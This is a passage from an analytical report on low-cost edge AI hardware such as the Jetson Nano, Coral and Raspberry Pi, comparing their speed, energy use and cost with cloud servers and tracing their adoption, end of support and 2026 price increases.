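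Larger models were a stronger reason to use a special chip. Google Coral lists ResNet-50 at 1.8 seconds per image on a processor like the Dev Board's and 56 milliseconds with the Edge TPU. DenseNet, another classifier, takes 1.0 seconds without the chip and 25 milliseconds with it. In the Munich tests, the Pi 4's processor was 1.7 times as fast as the Coral board's, and Allan found the Pi 5 nearly five times as fast as the Pi 4. Those ratios suggest that a Pi 5 would need roughly 0.2 seconds for ResNet-50, about four times as long as the 2019 accelerator takes. Allan's finding that the Pi 5 equaled the accelerator probably holds only for small detectors like the ones he tested.

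Accelerators also used less energy per image under constant load. In the Munich tests, the Coral board used about 1/24 as much as the Pi 4. But the Coral board's idle power was high, so at the Pi's top speed of eight images a second it would have drawn about 3.1 watts, only slightly less than the Pi's 3.5. The saving is large only when there are far more images than a Pi can process.

### Microcontrollers in 2026

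By 2026 some microcontrollers had built-in neural accelerators. *Is Low Power Enough?* (Lee, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) compared one of these, the STM32N6, with the Apollo4 Plus, a low-power microcontroller without an accelerator. Both ran the same version of MCUNet, which classifies 62.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The Apollo4 Plus used 4.15 seconds and 51.7 millijoules per image. The STM32N6 drew 41 times as much power but took only 13.8 milliseconds, so it used 7.1 millijoules per image.

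The STM32N6 could also run much larger models, partly because its board had 32 megabytes of extra memory. Its most accurate classifier reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the best one that fitted on the Apollo4 Plus. MobileNetV2, the standard model for the boards of 2019, is 13 points less accurate than the STM32N6's best classifier.

Lee and colleagues then tested a complete wildlife-camera cycle. Each device woke up, took a 5-megapixel photograph, saved it to a memory card, ran an object detector and sent a cropped image by long-range radio. The Apollo4 Plus took 25.2 seconds and 5.52 joules, and the STM32N6 took 2.5 seconds and 1.07 joules. The STM32N6 draws more power while asleep, 263 microwatts compared with 51, so it saves energy overall only if it takes enough pictures. The break-even number per day is

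$$n = \frac{86{,}400 \times (0.000263 - 0.000051)}{5.52 - 1.07} \approx 4$$

At 100 pictures a day, four AA batteries would last an estimated 381 days with the STM32N6 and 89 with the Apollo4 Plus. These estimates use the sleep power of the microcontrollers alone, so a real camera would probably not last as long.

The neural accelerator accounted for only about a tenth of the energy saved per picture, cutting the energy for object detection from 0.64 to 0.16 joules. Much more of the saving came from faster ordinary electronics. The STM32N6 wrote each photograph to the memory card in 0.3 seconds instead of 5.1, which cut the energy for that step from 4.04 to 0.07 joules. In this camera, the accelerator mattered more for speed and the choice of model than for battery life.

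Rising prices have given hobbyists another reason to consider microcontrollers. In November 2026, as memory costs pushed up the price of the larger Raspberry Pi boards, Tom's Hardware reported in *16GB Raspberry Pi 5 hiked to $385* that makers were already moving small projects to Raspberry Pi's Pico microcontroller board and the rival ESP32 family of chips, and more ambitious projects to small PCs. Many of the small projects probably involve no machine learning, but TensorFlow Lite Micro has run on the ESP32 since at least 2020. A program that relies on Linux and several gigabytes of memory cannot move to such a chip, but a keyword detector that needs 13 kilobytes can do so fairly easily.

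## When was a board a better choice than a data centre?

A camera with a network connection can work without its own accelerator by sending its pictures to a data centre, where a much larger processor labels them and returns the answers. In March 2020, Liang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared the two approaches by running the same models on small accelerators and on cloud hardware.

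### Small accelerators against servers

The researchers tested Intel's stick, the Coral USB Accelerator, the Jetson Nano and the more expensive Jetson TX2. They compared these with a Raspberry Pi 3 on its own, a server with an Intel Xeon processor, and an NVIDIA V100 data-centre graphics processor rented from Amazon. The accelerators and the V100 ran their makers' recommended software, while the Pi and the Xeon ran ordinary TensorFlow. The table gives the number of inputs each device processed per second when given one input at a time. The last model in the table recognises spoken keywords.

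| Model | Pi 3 | Intel stick | Coral USB | Nano | TX2 | Xeon | V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 85.6 | 43.2 | 89.2 | 43.5 | 729 |
| Inception V4 | 0.27 | 2.99 | 0.93 | 9.23 | 18.9 | 5.36 | 100 |
| SSD MobileNetV1 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 21.1 | 24.0 | 46.9 | 21.2 | 500 |
| SSD MobileNetV2 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 17.9 | 19.6 | 36.3 | 17.4 | 373 |
| Keyword model | 15.9 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 300 | 449 | 201 | 2,315 |

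The accelerators were 6 to 28 times as fast as the Pi on MobileNetV2 and 3.4 to 70 times as fast on Inception V4. Coral was the slowest accelerator on Inception V4, probably because it was plugged into a Raspberry Pi 3, which has a slow USB port.

The Nano beat the Xeon on four of the five models and roughly matched it on MobileNetV2, where the paper's text puts the Nano ahead but its table shows it very slightly behind. This is impressive for a $99 board, although the Xeon might have done better with software tuned for it, as the Raspberry Pi did in Allan's tests.

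The V100 was still 5 to 8 times as fast as the TX2, the best of the accelerators, at classifying images, and about 10 times as fast at detecting objects.

The accelerators compared better on energy. While running Inception V4, the Edge TPU drew 0.6 watts, Intel's stick 2.0, the Nano 4.0 and the TX2 5.1, compared with 112 for the V100 and 131 for the Xeon. Liang and colleagues report that the accelerators did 10 to 100 times as much work per watt as the Xeon. They report a lead over the V100 of 25.5 to 77% on Inception V4, but the lead is larger when calculated from their speed and power figures, ranging from about 1.7 times for the stick to 4 times for the TX2. On MobileNetV2, they found that the Edge TPU did 16 times as much work per watt as the V100.

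These power figures cover only the accelerator or processor, not the computer around it. If a host computer adds 3 watts, about what an idle Coral Dev Board drew in the Munich tests, the Edge TPU's result on MobileNetV2 falls from 143 images per joule to 24. That is still more than three times the V100's 6.5, which also excludes the power used by the rest of its server.

The results per dollar are less clear. Liang and colleagues reported in their conference slides that the accelerators had 10 to 100 times the throughput per dollar of both the cloud processor and the cloud GPU (graphics processor). In the paper, they claim that advantage only over general-purpose servers, and give the $399 TX2 just 1.3 times the V100's throughput per dollar. They also built a cluster of ten Nanos for about $1,500, roughly the price of one traditional server. If its speed grew in proportion to the number of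 boards, it could classify about 430 MobileNetV2 images per second on 90 watts, ten times as many images as the Xeon.

### The cost per hour

The purchase price of a V100 matters little to someone who rents one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) charged by the second, so a customer could use a V100 for a few minutes and pay only for that time. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P3 Instances* lists a server with one V100 at $3.06 per hour. A table on the Japanese programming site Qiita, *AWS EC2のGPUインスタンスの料金表(2020年8月時点)*, gives the same US price for August 2020.

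Suppose someone buys a $99 Nano, runs it for three years (26,280 hours) at 10 watts, and pays $0.15 per kilowatt-hour for electricity. The cost per hour is

$$\frac{\$99}{26{,}280} + 0.010 \times \$0.15 \approx \$0.0053$$

or about half a cent. The total over three years is $138, which would pay for 45 hours of the V100. Renting is therefore cheaper for someone who needs the server for less than about two and a half minutes a day, but a camera that has to watch a door around the clock would cost over $80,000 in server time.

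Renting a cloud V100 at $3.06 per hour would cost less than giving each camera its own Nano only if more than about 580 cameras shared it. But the V100 classified 729 MobileNetV2 images per second, so each of the 580 cameras could send only 1.25 frames per second. At ten frames per second per camera, the V100 could serve 72 cameras and would cost about eight times as much as 72 Nanos.

However, the V100 was an expensive choice for this work. AWS (2020) offered servers with NVIDIA's cheaper T4 from $0.526 per hour. Kleban and Kerin (2020), in *Cheaper Cloud AI deployments with NVIDIA T4 GPU price cut*, report that a T4 using 8-bit integers and batches of 128 could classify up to 4,267 images per second with ResNet-50, a much larger model than MobileNetV2.

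| Rented server | Price per hour | Cameras needed to match one Nano each | Frames per second for each camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, no commitment | $3.06 | 580 | 1.25 (MobileNetV2) |
| V100, three-year commitment | $1.05 | 200 | 3.7 (MobileNetV2) |
| T4, no commitment | $0.526 | 100 | 43 (ResNet-50) |

An owner of more than 100 cameras could in principle have saved money by renting a T4. The V100 would also have done better with batching, which Liang and colleagues found very effective on graphics processors.

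The comparison is even less favourable to the board when the pictures don't need to be classified immediately. A Nano that ran ResNet-50 continuously for three years at NVIDIA's figure of 36 images per second would classify 3.4 billion images for its $138. A rented T4 at full speed would classify the same number in about 222 hours for $117. For a smaller collection, the rental cost falls in proportion, while most of the board's cost stays the same. Someone with a million stored photographs could have classified them on a T4 for a few cents.

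Several costs are missing from these sums. The rented server has to receive and decode thousands of pictures per second, so the cheapest machine might be too small. The board needs a power supply and a memory card, and an hour or two of a technician's time could cost as much as the board. One Nano can also serve several cameras. NVIDIA demonstrated object detection on eight high-definition video streams at once. With eight cameras per board, the break-even point for the T4 rises from 100 cameras to 800.

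Rental prices for these older processors have changed little. Holori's *AWS p3.2xlarge Price* still listed the V100 server at $3.06 in June 2026, or about $0.55 for customers who accept frequent interruptions. By 2026, customers could also rent newer processors in the cloud, and the board had become more expensive.

### Delay

A board avoids the journey to the data centre, but it takes longer to do the calculation. Liang and colleagues measured an average network delay of 47.8 milliseconds to their Amazon server. Adding each device's processing time gives the following totals:

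| Model | Nano | V100 with network delay |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 23 ms | 49 ms |
| Inception V4 | 108 ms | 58 ms |

The Nano was about twice as fast as the data centre for the small model, but about half as fast for the large one.

In *To Offload or Not To Offload*, Ng, Irwin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a slower connection. They compared a Jetson TX2 and a newer Jetson Orin Nano with a nearby GPU server, over a link limited to 5 megabits per second. Even at its lowest clock speed, the Orin Nano ran MobileNetV2 faster than the server could return an answer. For Inception V4, the server was faster than either board at every setting. The boards were usually faster for YOLOv8n, an object detector that, like Inception V4, needs a lot of computation, because its much larger input images were slow to send.

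For a language model with 1.2 billion weights, the server reduced the average delay by up to 30 seconds. A written question contains very little data but takes a lot of arithmetic to answer, so the network delay hardly matters.

Queues could make a nearby server slower than a distant data centre. In *The Hidden cost of the Edge*, Ali-Eldin, Wang and Shenoy (2021) tested an image classification service on five separate servers, each 1 millisecond from its users, and on five identical servers that shared one queue in a data centre about 25 milliseconds away. The nearby servers were faster when they were not busy, but above about 60% of capacity the distant ones were faster on average. When the data centre was only 15 milliseconds away, its servers became faster at 40% of capacity.

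The reason is that a shared queue reduces waiting. Five bank tellers serving one queue keep customers waiting less than five branches with one teller each, where people can queue at one branch while another is empty. For the slowest 5% of requests, the distant servers became faster at even lower loads, at 40% of capacity for the 25-millisecond data centre and 25% for the closer one.

The same problem affects a board that receives pictures at random times, for example from several motion-activated cameras. If a board can process $\mu$ pictures per second and receives $\lambda$ on average, a standard formula that Ng and colleagues use gives the average wait as

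$$w = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} - \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

The Nano processed 43.2 MobileNetV2 images per second and had a 26-millisecond advantage over the V100. The average wait in the board's queue reaches 26 milliseconds at about 30 images per second, or 69% of its capacity. Beyond that rate, the data centre would return results sooner, provided it had no queue of its own. A single camera with a steady frame rate avoids the wait because the board can finish each frame before the next one arrives.

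### Network load

A camera that takes ten pictures per second, each 20 kilobytes after compression, uploads about 17 gigabytes a day. If a board processes the pictures locally and sends a ten-byte label for each one instead, the total is less than 9 megabytes.

When a board cannot run the whole model, it can run the first layers and send their output to the cloud. Liang and colleagues tried this with an Edge TPU and a cloud GPU. Splitting MobileNetV2 after its sixteenth layer reduced the data sent by 30% compared with sending a JPEG image. But excluding network delay, the split model took 13.6 milliseconds to run, while the cloud GPU could run the whole model in 1.5 milliseconds.

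Splitting Inception V4 between the board and a data centre brought no benefit because, according to the paper, the output of every layer was larger than the compressed picture. The researchers' slides make an exception for the last four layers, but by then the board has run almost the entire model, so there is little reason to send the remaining work to a data centre.

Liang and colleagues had better results with two separate models. A small model on the board classifies each picture first and gives a confidence score. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the board sends the picture to a larger model in the cloud. With a threshold of 0.5, this reduced network traffic by 41% for a standard MobileNetV2 on a TX2, and by 18% for a much smaller version on Intel's stick, backed up by the TX2. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduced the savings to 11% and 0.1%.

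Many pictures in this test went through both models, which took extra time. The combination of board and cloud was faster on average than the cloud alone only at thresholds below 0.45. The combination worked much better when a few kinds of object made up most of the pictures, as they might for a camera over a road. The small model could then handle most pictures with high confidence, and the average delay fell to about a quarter.

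### Privacy and sharing

Liang and colleagues did not measure privacy directly, but their traffic figures give a rough idea of how many pictures left the device. If the pictures were of similar size, the 41% saving means that 59% still went to the cloud. At the higher threshold, 89% did. A picture's content mattered only if it affected the confidence score. A home camera that sends difficult cases to a server therefore offers much less privacy than one that processes everything locally, even if the maker can truthfully advertise on-device AI.

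Splitting a model keeps the original picture on the board, but the intermediate numbers come from that picture and could still reveal something about it.

Local processing also doesn't protect people who share a device. Liang and colleagues loaded several copies of an object detector onto each accelerator, as if each copy belonged to a different user. The Nano could hold two, the TX2 four and Intel's stick eight. The 66-megabyte model took up 1,244 megabytes on the NVIDIA boards, mostly because of NVIDIA's general-purpose software. The Edge TPU could run 79 copies by swapping them in and out of the Raspberry Pi's memory, and slowed gradually as the number grew.

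None of the four devices isolated users from one another, so one user's program could read or even overwrite another's model. Liang and colleagues concluded that the devices were not yet suitable for a service with several customers. The lack of isolation matters little for a hobbyist's robot, but a landlord running several tenants' cameras on one board would have had to trust every tenant's software. Ng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many edge accelerators still lacked the isolation features of cloud GPUs.

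### Training

Training on a full-sized dataset stayed in the data centre. A common way to train a model like ResNet-18 is to make 90 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. At the 16 images per second mentioned earlier, this would take a Nano

$$\frac{90 \times 1{,}280{,}000}{16} = 7{,}200{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 83 days. Judging by the size of NVIDIA's sample, the images would also need about 144 gigabytes of storage, nine times the capacity of the smallest memory card the company recommended.

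This kind of job took minutes on rented V100s. AWS reports that customers trained ResNet-50, a larger model, in 18 minutes on 16 servers. In its announcement *New – EC2 P3dn GPU Instances*, AWS says that fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, trained the same model on a million images for $40.

The Nano's 83 days would have cost only about $11 at the hourly rate above, so the main obstacle was time. Developers usually train a model several times to correct mistakes and try different settings. A Nano could complete 13 such runs in three years.

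Adapting an existing model was much more practical. NVIDIA said two to five passes through the training images could be enough for usable results. With 200,000 images, that would take the Nano 6 to 16 hours for ResNet-18, or 2 to 6 hours for AlexNet, an older classifier that the board trained at 45 images per second. A user with a few thousand pictures could finish in under an hour.

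## Who gained access, and what did they use the boards for?

There seem to be no public sales figures for the Jetson Nano, the Coral products or Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. The evidence of wider access is mostly NVIDIA's counts of its developers, a few facts about its courses, and accounts of particular projects. Companies with products to sell published most of this evidence, so it includes very few failed projects.

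### NVIDIA's developer counts

The figures below come from NVIDIA's launch slides for the Nano, VentureBeat's report on an October 2020 event, NVIDIA (2022), an August 2025 NVIDIA post, and NVIDIA (2026).

| Date | Developers | What the number covers | Business customers | Developers per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 200,000 | all Jetson products | 2,000 | 100 |
| October 2020 | 700,000 | supposedly the $99 Nano kit | no figure | no figure |
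| March 2022 | 1 million | all Jetson products | 6,000 | 167 |
| August 2025 | 2 million | NVIDIA's "robotics stack" | 7,000 | 286 |
| August 2026 | 3 million | NVIDIA's "robotics stack" | no figure | no figure |

The 700,000 figure probably covers the whole Jetson range, not only the Nano. VentureBeat attributes it to NVIDIA's Deepu Talla, but the developer rbonghi (2020) wrote at the same time, in *NVIDIA Jetson Nano 2Gb*, that "tens of thousands" of people had adopted the Nano kit. Seventeen months later, NVIDIA counted a million developers for the whole range.

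NVIDIA appears to have gained 500,000 Jetson developers in the 19 months after the Nano went on sale, compared with 160,000 in the two years before. The $99 kit probably caused part of this increase, though interest in machine learning was growing anyway. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of developers rose fivefold and the number of customers threefold, as one would expect if many newcomers were learners and hobbyists.

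The "robotics stack" in the last two rows also includes software, so some of those developers may never have owned a Jetson. Even the earlier counts are a poor guide to the number of boards, because a class of thirty might share five kits and one robot maker might buy thousands of modules.

### Students and hobbyists

One of NVIDIA's first projects for the Nano was the JetBot, a small wheeled robot that people could build from free plans for under $250. It needed a Nano, a camera, motors and a motor controller, a battery pack and a 3D-printed chassis. The $99 board made up about 40% of that budget, and a student without a 3D printer had to find someone to print the chassis.

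NVIDIA supplied lessons in Python. Learners controlled the motors from a program, then trained the robot to detect obstacles, follow people or objects, and keep to a path on the floor. At the speed given earlier, retraining AlexNet on the Nano with 500 pictures would take about a minute, so a beginner could collect pictures, retrain the robot, watch it fail and try again within one lesson.

SparkFun's *NVIDIA Goes Live with Complimentary Course* describes a free eight-hour online course for the Nano. Learners had to submit their own project to earn the certificate that NVIDIA launched with the $59 kit. Pinto's *Meet the Jetson Specialists Inspiring an Exciting AI and Robotics Future* quotes ten of the first people to earn it, from ten places including Pakistan, Mexico, Turkey and India. Muhammad Uzair Khattak, a research assistant in Pakistan, recommended the $59 kit for people on "tight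 budgets".

Half of the ten people NVIDIA featured in a promotional article already worked in the technology industry, and most of the others were students or researchers. NVIDIA chose them, so they may not be typical. The company seems not to have published how many people enrolled in its courses or earned the certificate. A teacher quoted by NVIDIA said most people at one workshop had never used a Nano before, which is weak evidence that the teaching reached newcomers.

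Jetson also had an international following before the cheap kit existed. By March 2019, NVIDIA counted more than 4,000 attendees at 35 meet-ups in 13 countries.

Home security was another use for hobbyists. Pressman (2019) suggested it in *Nvidia Has a Cheap A.I.-Focused Computer for the Do-it-Yourself Crowd* when the Nano came out. Coral owners could use Frigate, a free program that runs on a home computer and detects objects such as people and cars in security camera video. It works with the Coral USB Accelerator and the plug-in cards. By Allan's timings, one accelerator is fast enough for several cameras.

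Frigate's documentation now advises against Coral for most new installations, except in systems that must use very little power or computers that cannot use other accelerators. It still describes Coral as one of the most power-efficient devices for object detection.

### Researchers with small budgets

At launch prices, a laboratory could buy a Jetson Nano, a Coral USB Accelerator and an Intel stick for $273 in total, less than half the price of one Jetson TX2 kit in 2017. Researchers at the University of Trento considered all three for an insect trap that would warn apple growers about codling moths, whose larvae damage the fruit. They chose Intel's stick, partly because it accepted more kinds of model than Coral and used less power than the Nano, according to *Automated Pest Detection with DNN on the Edge for Precision Agriculture* (Albanese, Nardello and Brunelli, 2021). The Nano was also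 not yet available when their project began.

Growers normally inspect such traps once a week and spray when they find two moths. The Trento trap checks its catch automatically twice a day. A microcontroller switches on a Raspberry Pi 3, and a camera photographs the insects attracted by a pheromone. An ordinary image-processing program blurs the picture and traces outlines to find individual insects. A neural network then classifies each one as a codling moth or not. The trap sends the result, a few bytes, by long-range radio and switches off.

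Albanese and colleagues tried three networks, with and without the stick. The table shows the networks' accuracy and the energy used for one complete check, including startup and shutdown.

| Network | Accuracy | Pi 3 alone | Pi 3 with stick | Pi 4 alone | Pi 4 with stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 96.1% | 123 J | 133 J | 139 J | 159 J |
| MobileNetV2 | 95.1% | 186 J | 145 J | 200 J | 183 J |
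| VGG16 | 97.9% | 181 J | 148 J | 165 J | 158 J |

The stick reduced energy use with the two larger networks but increased it with LeNet-5, a very small network designed to read handwritten characters. On the Pi 3, the increase was ten joules, six of which went into shutting down. The version of the trap that used the least energy had no accelerator, even though the team had designed the hardware around one. Starting up and shutting down took 46% of that version's energy, so a computer that started faster would have helped more than a faster chip.

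The battery could power about 200 checks with LeNet-5 on the Pi 3, enough for roughly three months. Even under a cloudy sky, a 14 by 10 centimetre solar panel could collect in 23 minutes the energy needed for one check, so the trap could in principle run indefinitely.

In a test on 900 pictures, LeNet-5 missed about 32 of 625 codling moths and mistook two or three of 275 other insects for moths. These results may be too optimistic, because the researchers appear to have expanded 1,100 original pictures to 4,400 with altered copies before dividing them into training and test sets. If so, some test pictures were probably flipped or shifted copies of training pictures. The researchers built and measured a prototype but did not report testing it for a full season in an orchard.

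The trap shows that a university group could build a working field instrument from hobby parts. It is weaker evidence about what researchers without grants could do, because the Italian government and the telephone company TIM supported the work. There seems to be no survey of how many poorly funded laboratories adopted the boards.

### Small firms

The American company Olea Edge Analytics used the Coral USB Accelerator to find faulty water meters. Its device fits onto commercial and industrial customers' large meters, on which a small error can cost a city a lot of money. A camera monitors the meter's dial, a magnetic sensor tracks the turbine inside, and an acoustic sensor picks up the sound of the water. A model processes the data, and Olea compares the results with billing records, according to Route Fifty's *AI-based monitoring spots water meter issues* (2020). The device sends only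 alerts and selected data to the cloud over a mobile network.

According to Coral, the project's sensors produced too much data to process in the cloud. The accelerator also shortened each calculation, which saved power and let the device take more samples.

Olea's largest reported success was in Atlanta, where it monitored 700 meters. Smart Water Magazine reports that the monitoring identified $10 million in increased revenue in less than 12 months, or about $14,300 per meter. UNITRACC's *Olea Edge Analytics Expands Partnership with City of Atlanta* calls the same sum "potential revenue", which is probably more accurate, since the city still had to repair the meters and collect the money. WaterWorld's *Metering Magic* reports that 21 meters in a separate group of 50 were underperforming.

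These numbers come from Olea's customers and publicity, and they do not show how much the neural network contributed. The other sensors, or a careful manual inspection of the same meters, might have found many of the faults.

Atlanta agreed to pay $3.9 million for the next 1,600 sensors, about $2,440 each. A $75 Coral accelerator would be 3% of that. A firm selling at this price could have afforded a more expensive chip, so the accelerator's small size and low power use probably mattered more than its price in the finished product. The low price mattered at the start, when a small firm could buy one accelerator to test its idea.

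Farmwave, another Coral customer, measured how much corn a combine harvester leaves behind. Before this, farmers had to stop and count the grains on the ground by hand, which few wanted to do with a half-million-dollar machine idle. Farmwave mounted cameras and a Coral accelerator on the harvester and trained its own models to count the grains. A display in the cab shows the result, so the driver can adjust the machine while it is moving. Google says this can make a big difference to yield but gives no measurements.

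### Manufacturers

NVIDIA says more than 6,000 companies have built Jetson into their products, and a third of them are start-ups. That makes about 2,000 start-ups, as many customers as Jetson had in total in 2019. The count covers the whole Jetson range, including modules that cost over $1,000, so it does not measure how many companies used the Nano.

Manufacturers had reasons to buy modules even when kits were cheaper. NVIDIA's *Jetson Platform Overview* (2021) lists a five-year operating life for commercial modules in continuous use. Manufacturers could solder Google's Coral Accelerator Module directly onto their own circuit boards, and in late 2020 Google named four companies already using it. Google also used Coral in its own Series One video-meeting equipment to remove background noise.

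Some companies used the hobby products directly. Google reports that Kura Sushi, a Japanese restaurant chain, built a quality-control system from a Raspberry Pi and a Coral USB Accelerator.

Companies have chosen more recent Jetson modules for delivery drones and household robots. NVIDIA reported in August 2026 that Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was using the Jetson Orin Nano Super in its fleet, and that Matic, which makes cleaning robots, was adopting the next module, the Orin Nano 2, to add conversation and gesture recognition. NVIDIA expects to release the Orin Nano 2 in the first half of 2027, so Matic's use of it is still only planned.

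### Phones and other consumer devices

Far more people already had on-device AI in their phones. Facebook's 2019 study covered a billion or more devices, at least 1,400 for every one of the 700,000 Jetson developers in 2020. These devices included more than ten thousand phone and tablet models with over two thousand main chips. There seems to be no comparable recent count of the phones, speakers and cameras that run neural networks, but even NVIDIA's 3 million developers in 2026 equal at most 0.3% of the number of devices in the 2019 study.

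Board owners had more control over on-device machine learning than phone owners did. Instagram's camera effects used a neural network, but Facebook chose the model and decided what it did. Wu and colleagues noted that few phones had dedicated neural processors at the time, and that even fewer let outside programmers use them. A Jetson owner could replace the model, connect motors to the board and leave it running in a greenhouse. The boards added a small number of people who could build such systems, though nearly everyone who used one did so on a phone.

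Facebook also needed accelerators less than the board makers' advertising might suggest. It supported thousands of different phones, which was easier to do on their ordinary processors. Wu and colleagues gave lower power use and steadier timing as the main reasons to switch to a special processor, and higher speed as a secondary benefit. Facebook found switching more practical on devices such as its Oculus headsets, where it controlled both the hardware and the software.

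### Barriers other than price

Where a person lived still affected what they could buy. Tank announced in October 2019 that the new Coral cards were available worldwide through the distributor Mouser, but Ghana was the only African country on his list of new markets for the Dev Board. A buyer elsewhere might find a seller abroad, but postage and import taxes could add a lot to the price of a $75 accelerator.

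Using the boards also took skill. A ready-made model was enough for detecting people or cars, but other tasks required new pictures and further training of the model. NVIDIA's 2021 overview gives the example of adding emergency vehicles to a detector that already recognises cars, people and road signs. This takes thousands of labelled images instead of millions, which is still many hours of work for one person.

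Kris Kersey, a hobbyist in Atlanta, spent over two years building an Iron Man helmet that detects objects and displays information in front of the wearer's eyes. It contains a Jetson Xavier NX, whose kit cost $399 in 2021. Kersey began with NVIDIA's free tutorial and told the company that the software was more than half the work.

Coral's conversion tools were another obstacle. Google's *Developer updates from Coral* says that making a custom model that works with the Edge TPU can be "tricky", and offers tutorials that run in Google's cloud. According to Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO object detectors, the Edge TPU compiler runs only on Linux computers with Intel-type processors, so Raspberry Pi owners needed the cloud or a second computer to prepare a model.

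#### Intel's sticks

Buyers also depended on the maker to update the software. Intel took the last orders for its first stick in October 2019, a little over two years after launch. It ended technical support in April 2021 and planned no further updates to the stick's original software kit.

The second stick lasted slightly longer. According to Intel, the last order date was 28 February 2022, technical support ended 16 months later, in June 2023, and warranty support ended in June 2024.

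The OpenVINO toolkit supports the second stick only up to version 2022.3. Owners can keep running models that already work, but they have to stay with an old version of the toolkit, and newer models may not convert. Intel recommended that developers move to its Edge AI Box for video analytics, which is not an obvious replacement for a $99 stick in a student's robot.

#### Coral

Google's support for Coral faded more gradually. Jeff Geerling, who writes about small computers, had trouble installing Coral's outdated Python library on Debian 12, a version of Linux. Some of the developers suggested installing an older version, but old versions eventually stop receiving security fixes, which is a drawback for a home camera system. Geerling instead ran Coral's software in a container, which keeps an older set of programs separate from the rest of the computer.

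In April 2026 Google archived the Linux driver for the plug-in cards and no longer maintains it. Card owners with recent versions of Linux now rely on copies that volunteers have modified. The USB Accelerator does not need this driver, and some owners have got it working with a newer Google library. Coral hardware is still useful to people with the skill to get it working, but has become a poor choice for beginners.

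Google's newer project, Coral NPU, is a free design that chip companies can build into their own products. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that it is not a direct replacement for Coral and that customers had wanted support for more than TensorFlow Lite. Google expects existing models to run on the new chips with little or no conversion. Coral owners can switch only by buying suitable hardware from other companies once it goes on sale.

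An open design could make users less dependent on Google, since several companies could manufacture compatible chips. But each company would still have to maintain drivers for its own products.

### Surveillance

Cheap boards also made it easier to watch people. NVIDIA's 2021 overview lists free models that detect people, faces and vehicles, and it includes public safety and access control among the uses for the company's video software. The face detection models locate faces but do not identify them. To identify a face, a developer adds a second model that turns it into a list of numbers, then compares that list with those of known people. This requires a modest amount of extra computation. Customers who bought boards from hobby shops did not have to explain what they were for.

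There seem to be no figures on how many people used these boards for face recognition, so it is hard to judge how much harm they did. Businesses and governments could run face recognition on ordinary servers without a $99 board, so the boards mainly lowered the cost for small users, such as landlords or shop owners.

Tank reports that the company care.ai was using Coral in a device that helps hospitals respond to falls and prevent bed sores. Such a device can also intrude on patients. It would monitor them even if the recordings never left the building, and the hospital would decide what to record and who could see it.

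## What does the same money buy in 2026?

In March 2019, $99 bought NVIDIA's Jetson Nano kit with 4 gigabytes of memory. By December 2026, NVIDIA's cheapest current kit, the Jetson Orin Nano Super, cost $399. A buyer with $99 could still get a Raspberry Pi 5 with 2 gigabytes of memory, for $77.50.

That Pi is good value for running the small vision models of 2019. In Allan's tests, the Pi 5 ran object detectors about as fast as a Coral USB Accelerator. In 2019, the accelerator and the cheapest Raspberry Pi 4 together cost $110. The hardware needed for these models has thus kept getting cheaper, despite the recent price increases. Language models need far more memory, which is the part that has become expensive.

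### Prices since 2020

NVIDIA's $59 starting price did not last. A version of NVIDIA's *Jetson FAQ* from about 2023 lists the 2-gigabyte Nano kit as discontinued and the 4-gigabyte kit at $149, up from $99 at launch. NVIDIA has also discontinued the 4-gigabyte kit, according to its *Jetson Nano Developer Kit EOL*. The newer Jetson Orin Nano kit cost $499 until December 2024, when NVIDIA cut the price to $249 and released software that ran the same hardware at higher clock speeds. It sold the combination as the Orin Nano Super, and existing owners could install the software too.

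In July 2026, NVIDIA raised the price of the Orin Nano Super kit to $399. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* lists 19 products with increases of 33% to 101%. The module version of the original Nano went from $99 to $199, which is 54% more than its 2019 price.

JetsonHacks' *August 2026 newsletter* (2026), written for Jetson developers, points out that the Orin Nano kit is still $100 cheaper than at its 2023 launch. But a beginner in 2020 could start for $59, and general inflation explains only a small part of the increase since then.

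The July increase also ended a discount for beginners. In 2019 the Nano kit cost $30 less than the bare module, and until July 2026 the Orin Nano kit cost $50 less than its 8-gigabyte module. The Orin Nano kit and that module now each cost $399.

Raspberry Pi raised its prices in several steps. *A 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 now costs 50% more* (Sneddon, 2026) traces the price of the 2-gigabyte Pi 4 from $45 at launch in 2019 to $35 later, $45 again in 2021, $55 in February 2026 and $67.50 from 1 October. The price of the largest model, the 16-gigabyte Pi 5, rose much more. In *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products*, the company's chief executive, Upton (2026), announced on 2 November that it would go up by $80 to $385, over three times its launch price.

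### Why memory became expensive

Makers of small boards have to compete for memory with AI data centres, which use enormous amounts of it. *Why the Raspberry Pi 5 now costs three times its launch price* (James, 2026) attributes the memory shortage to this demand. The growth of AI in data centres has therefore made it more expensive to run AI on small boards.

Upton wrote that memory costs had risen steeply for two years and that Raspberry Pi could not find another source of 16-gigabyte chips. Sneddon reports that Pine64, a smaller maker of Linux devices, stopped production because of memory and storage costs. According to CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices*, some single-board computers have quadrupled in price since 2024.

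Raspberry Pi's prices fit this explanation well. In October, the company added $12.50 to the price of its 2-gigabyte models but left the 1-gigabyte models unchanged (Upton, 2026, *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5*). The model with the most memory has had the largest increase.

NVIDIA's July increases are harder to explain, because the company gave no reason for them. In February it had raised the price of the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI, from $3,999 to $4,699, and in NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) it blamed the memory supply. Memory is probably the main cause of the July increases too. But the amounts don't follow the quantity of memory on each module:

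| Module | Increase in July 2026 | Increase per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano, 4 GB | $150 | $37.50 |
| Orin Nano, 8 GB | $100 | $12.50 |
| Orin NX, 8 GB | $250 | $31.25 |
| Orin NX, 16 GB | $400 | $25.00 |
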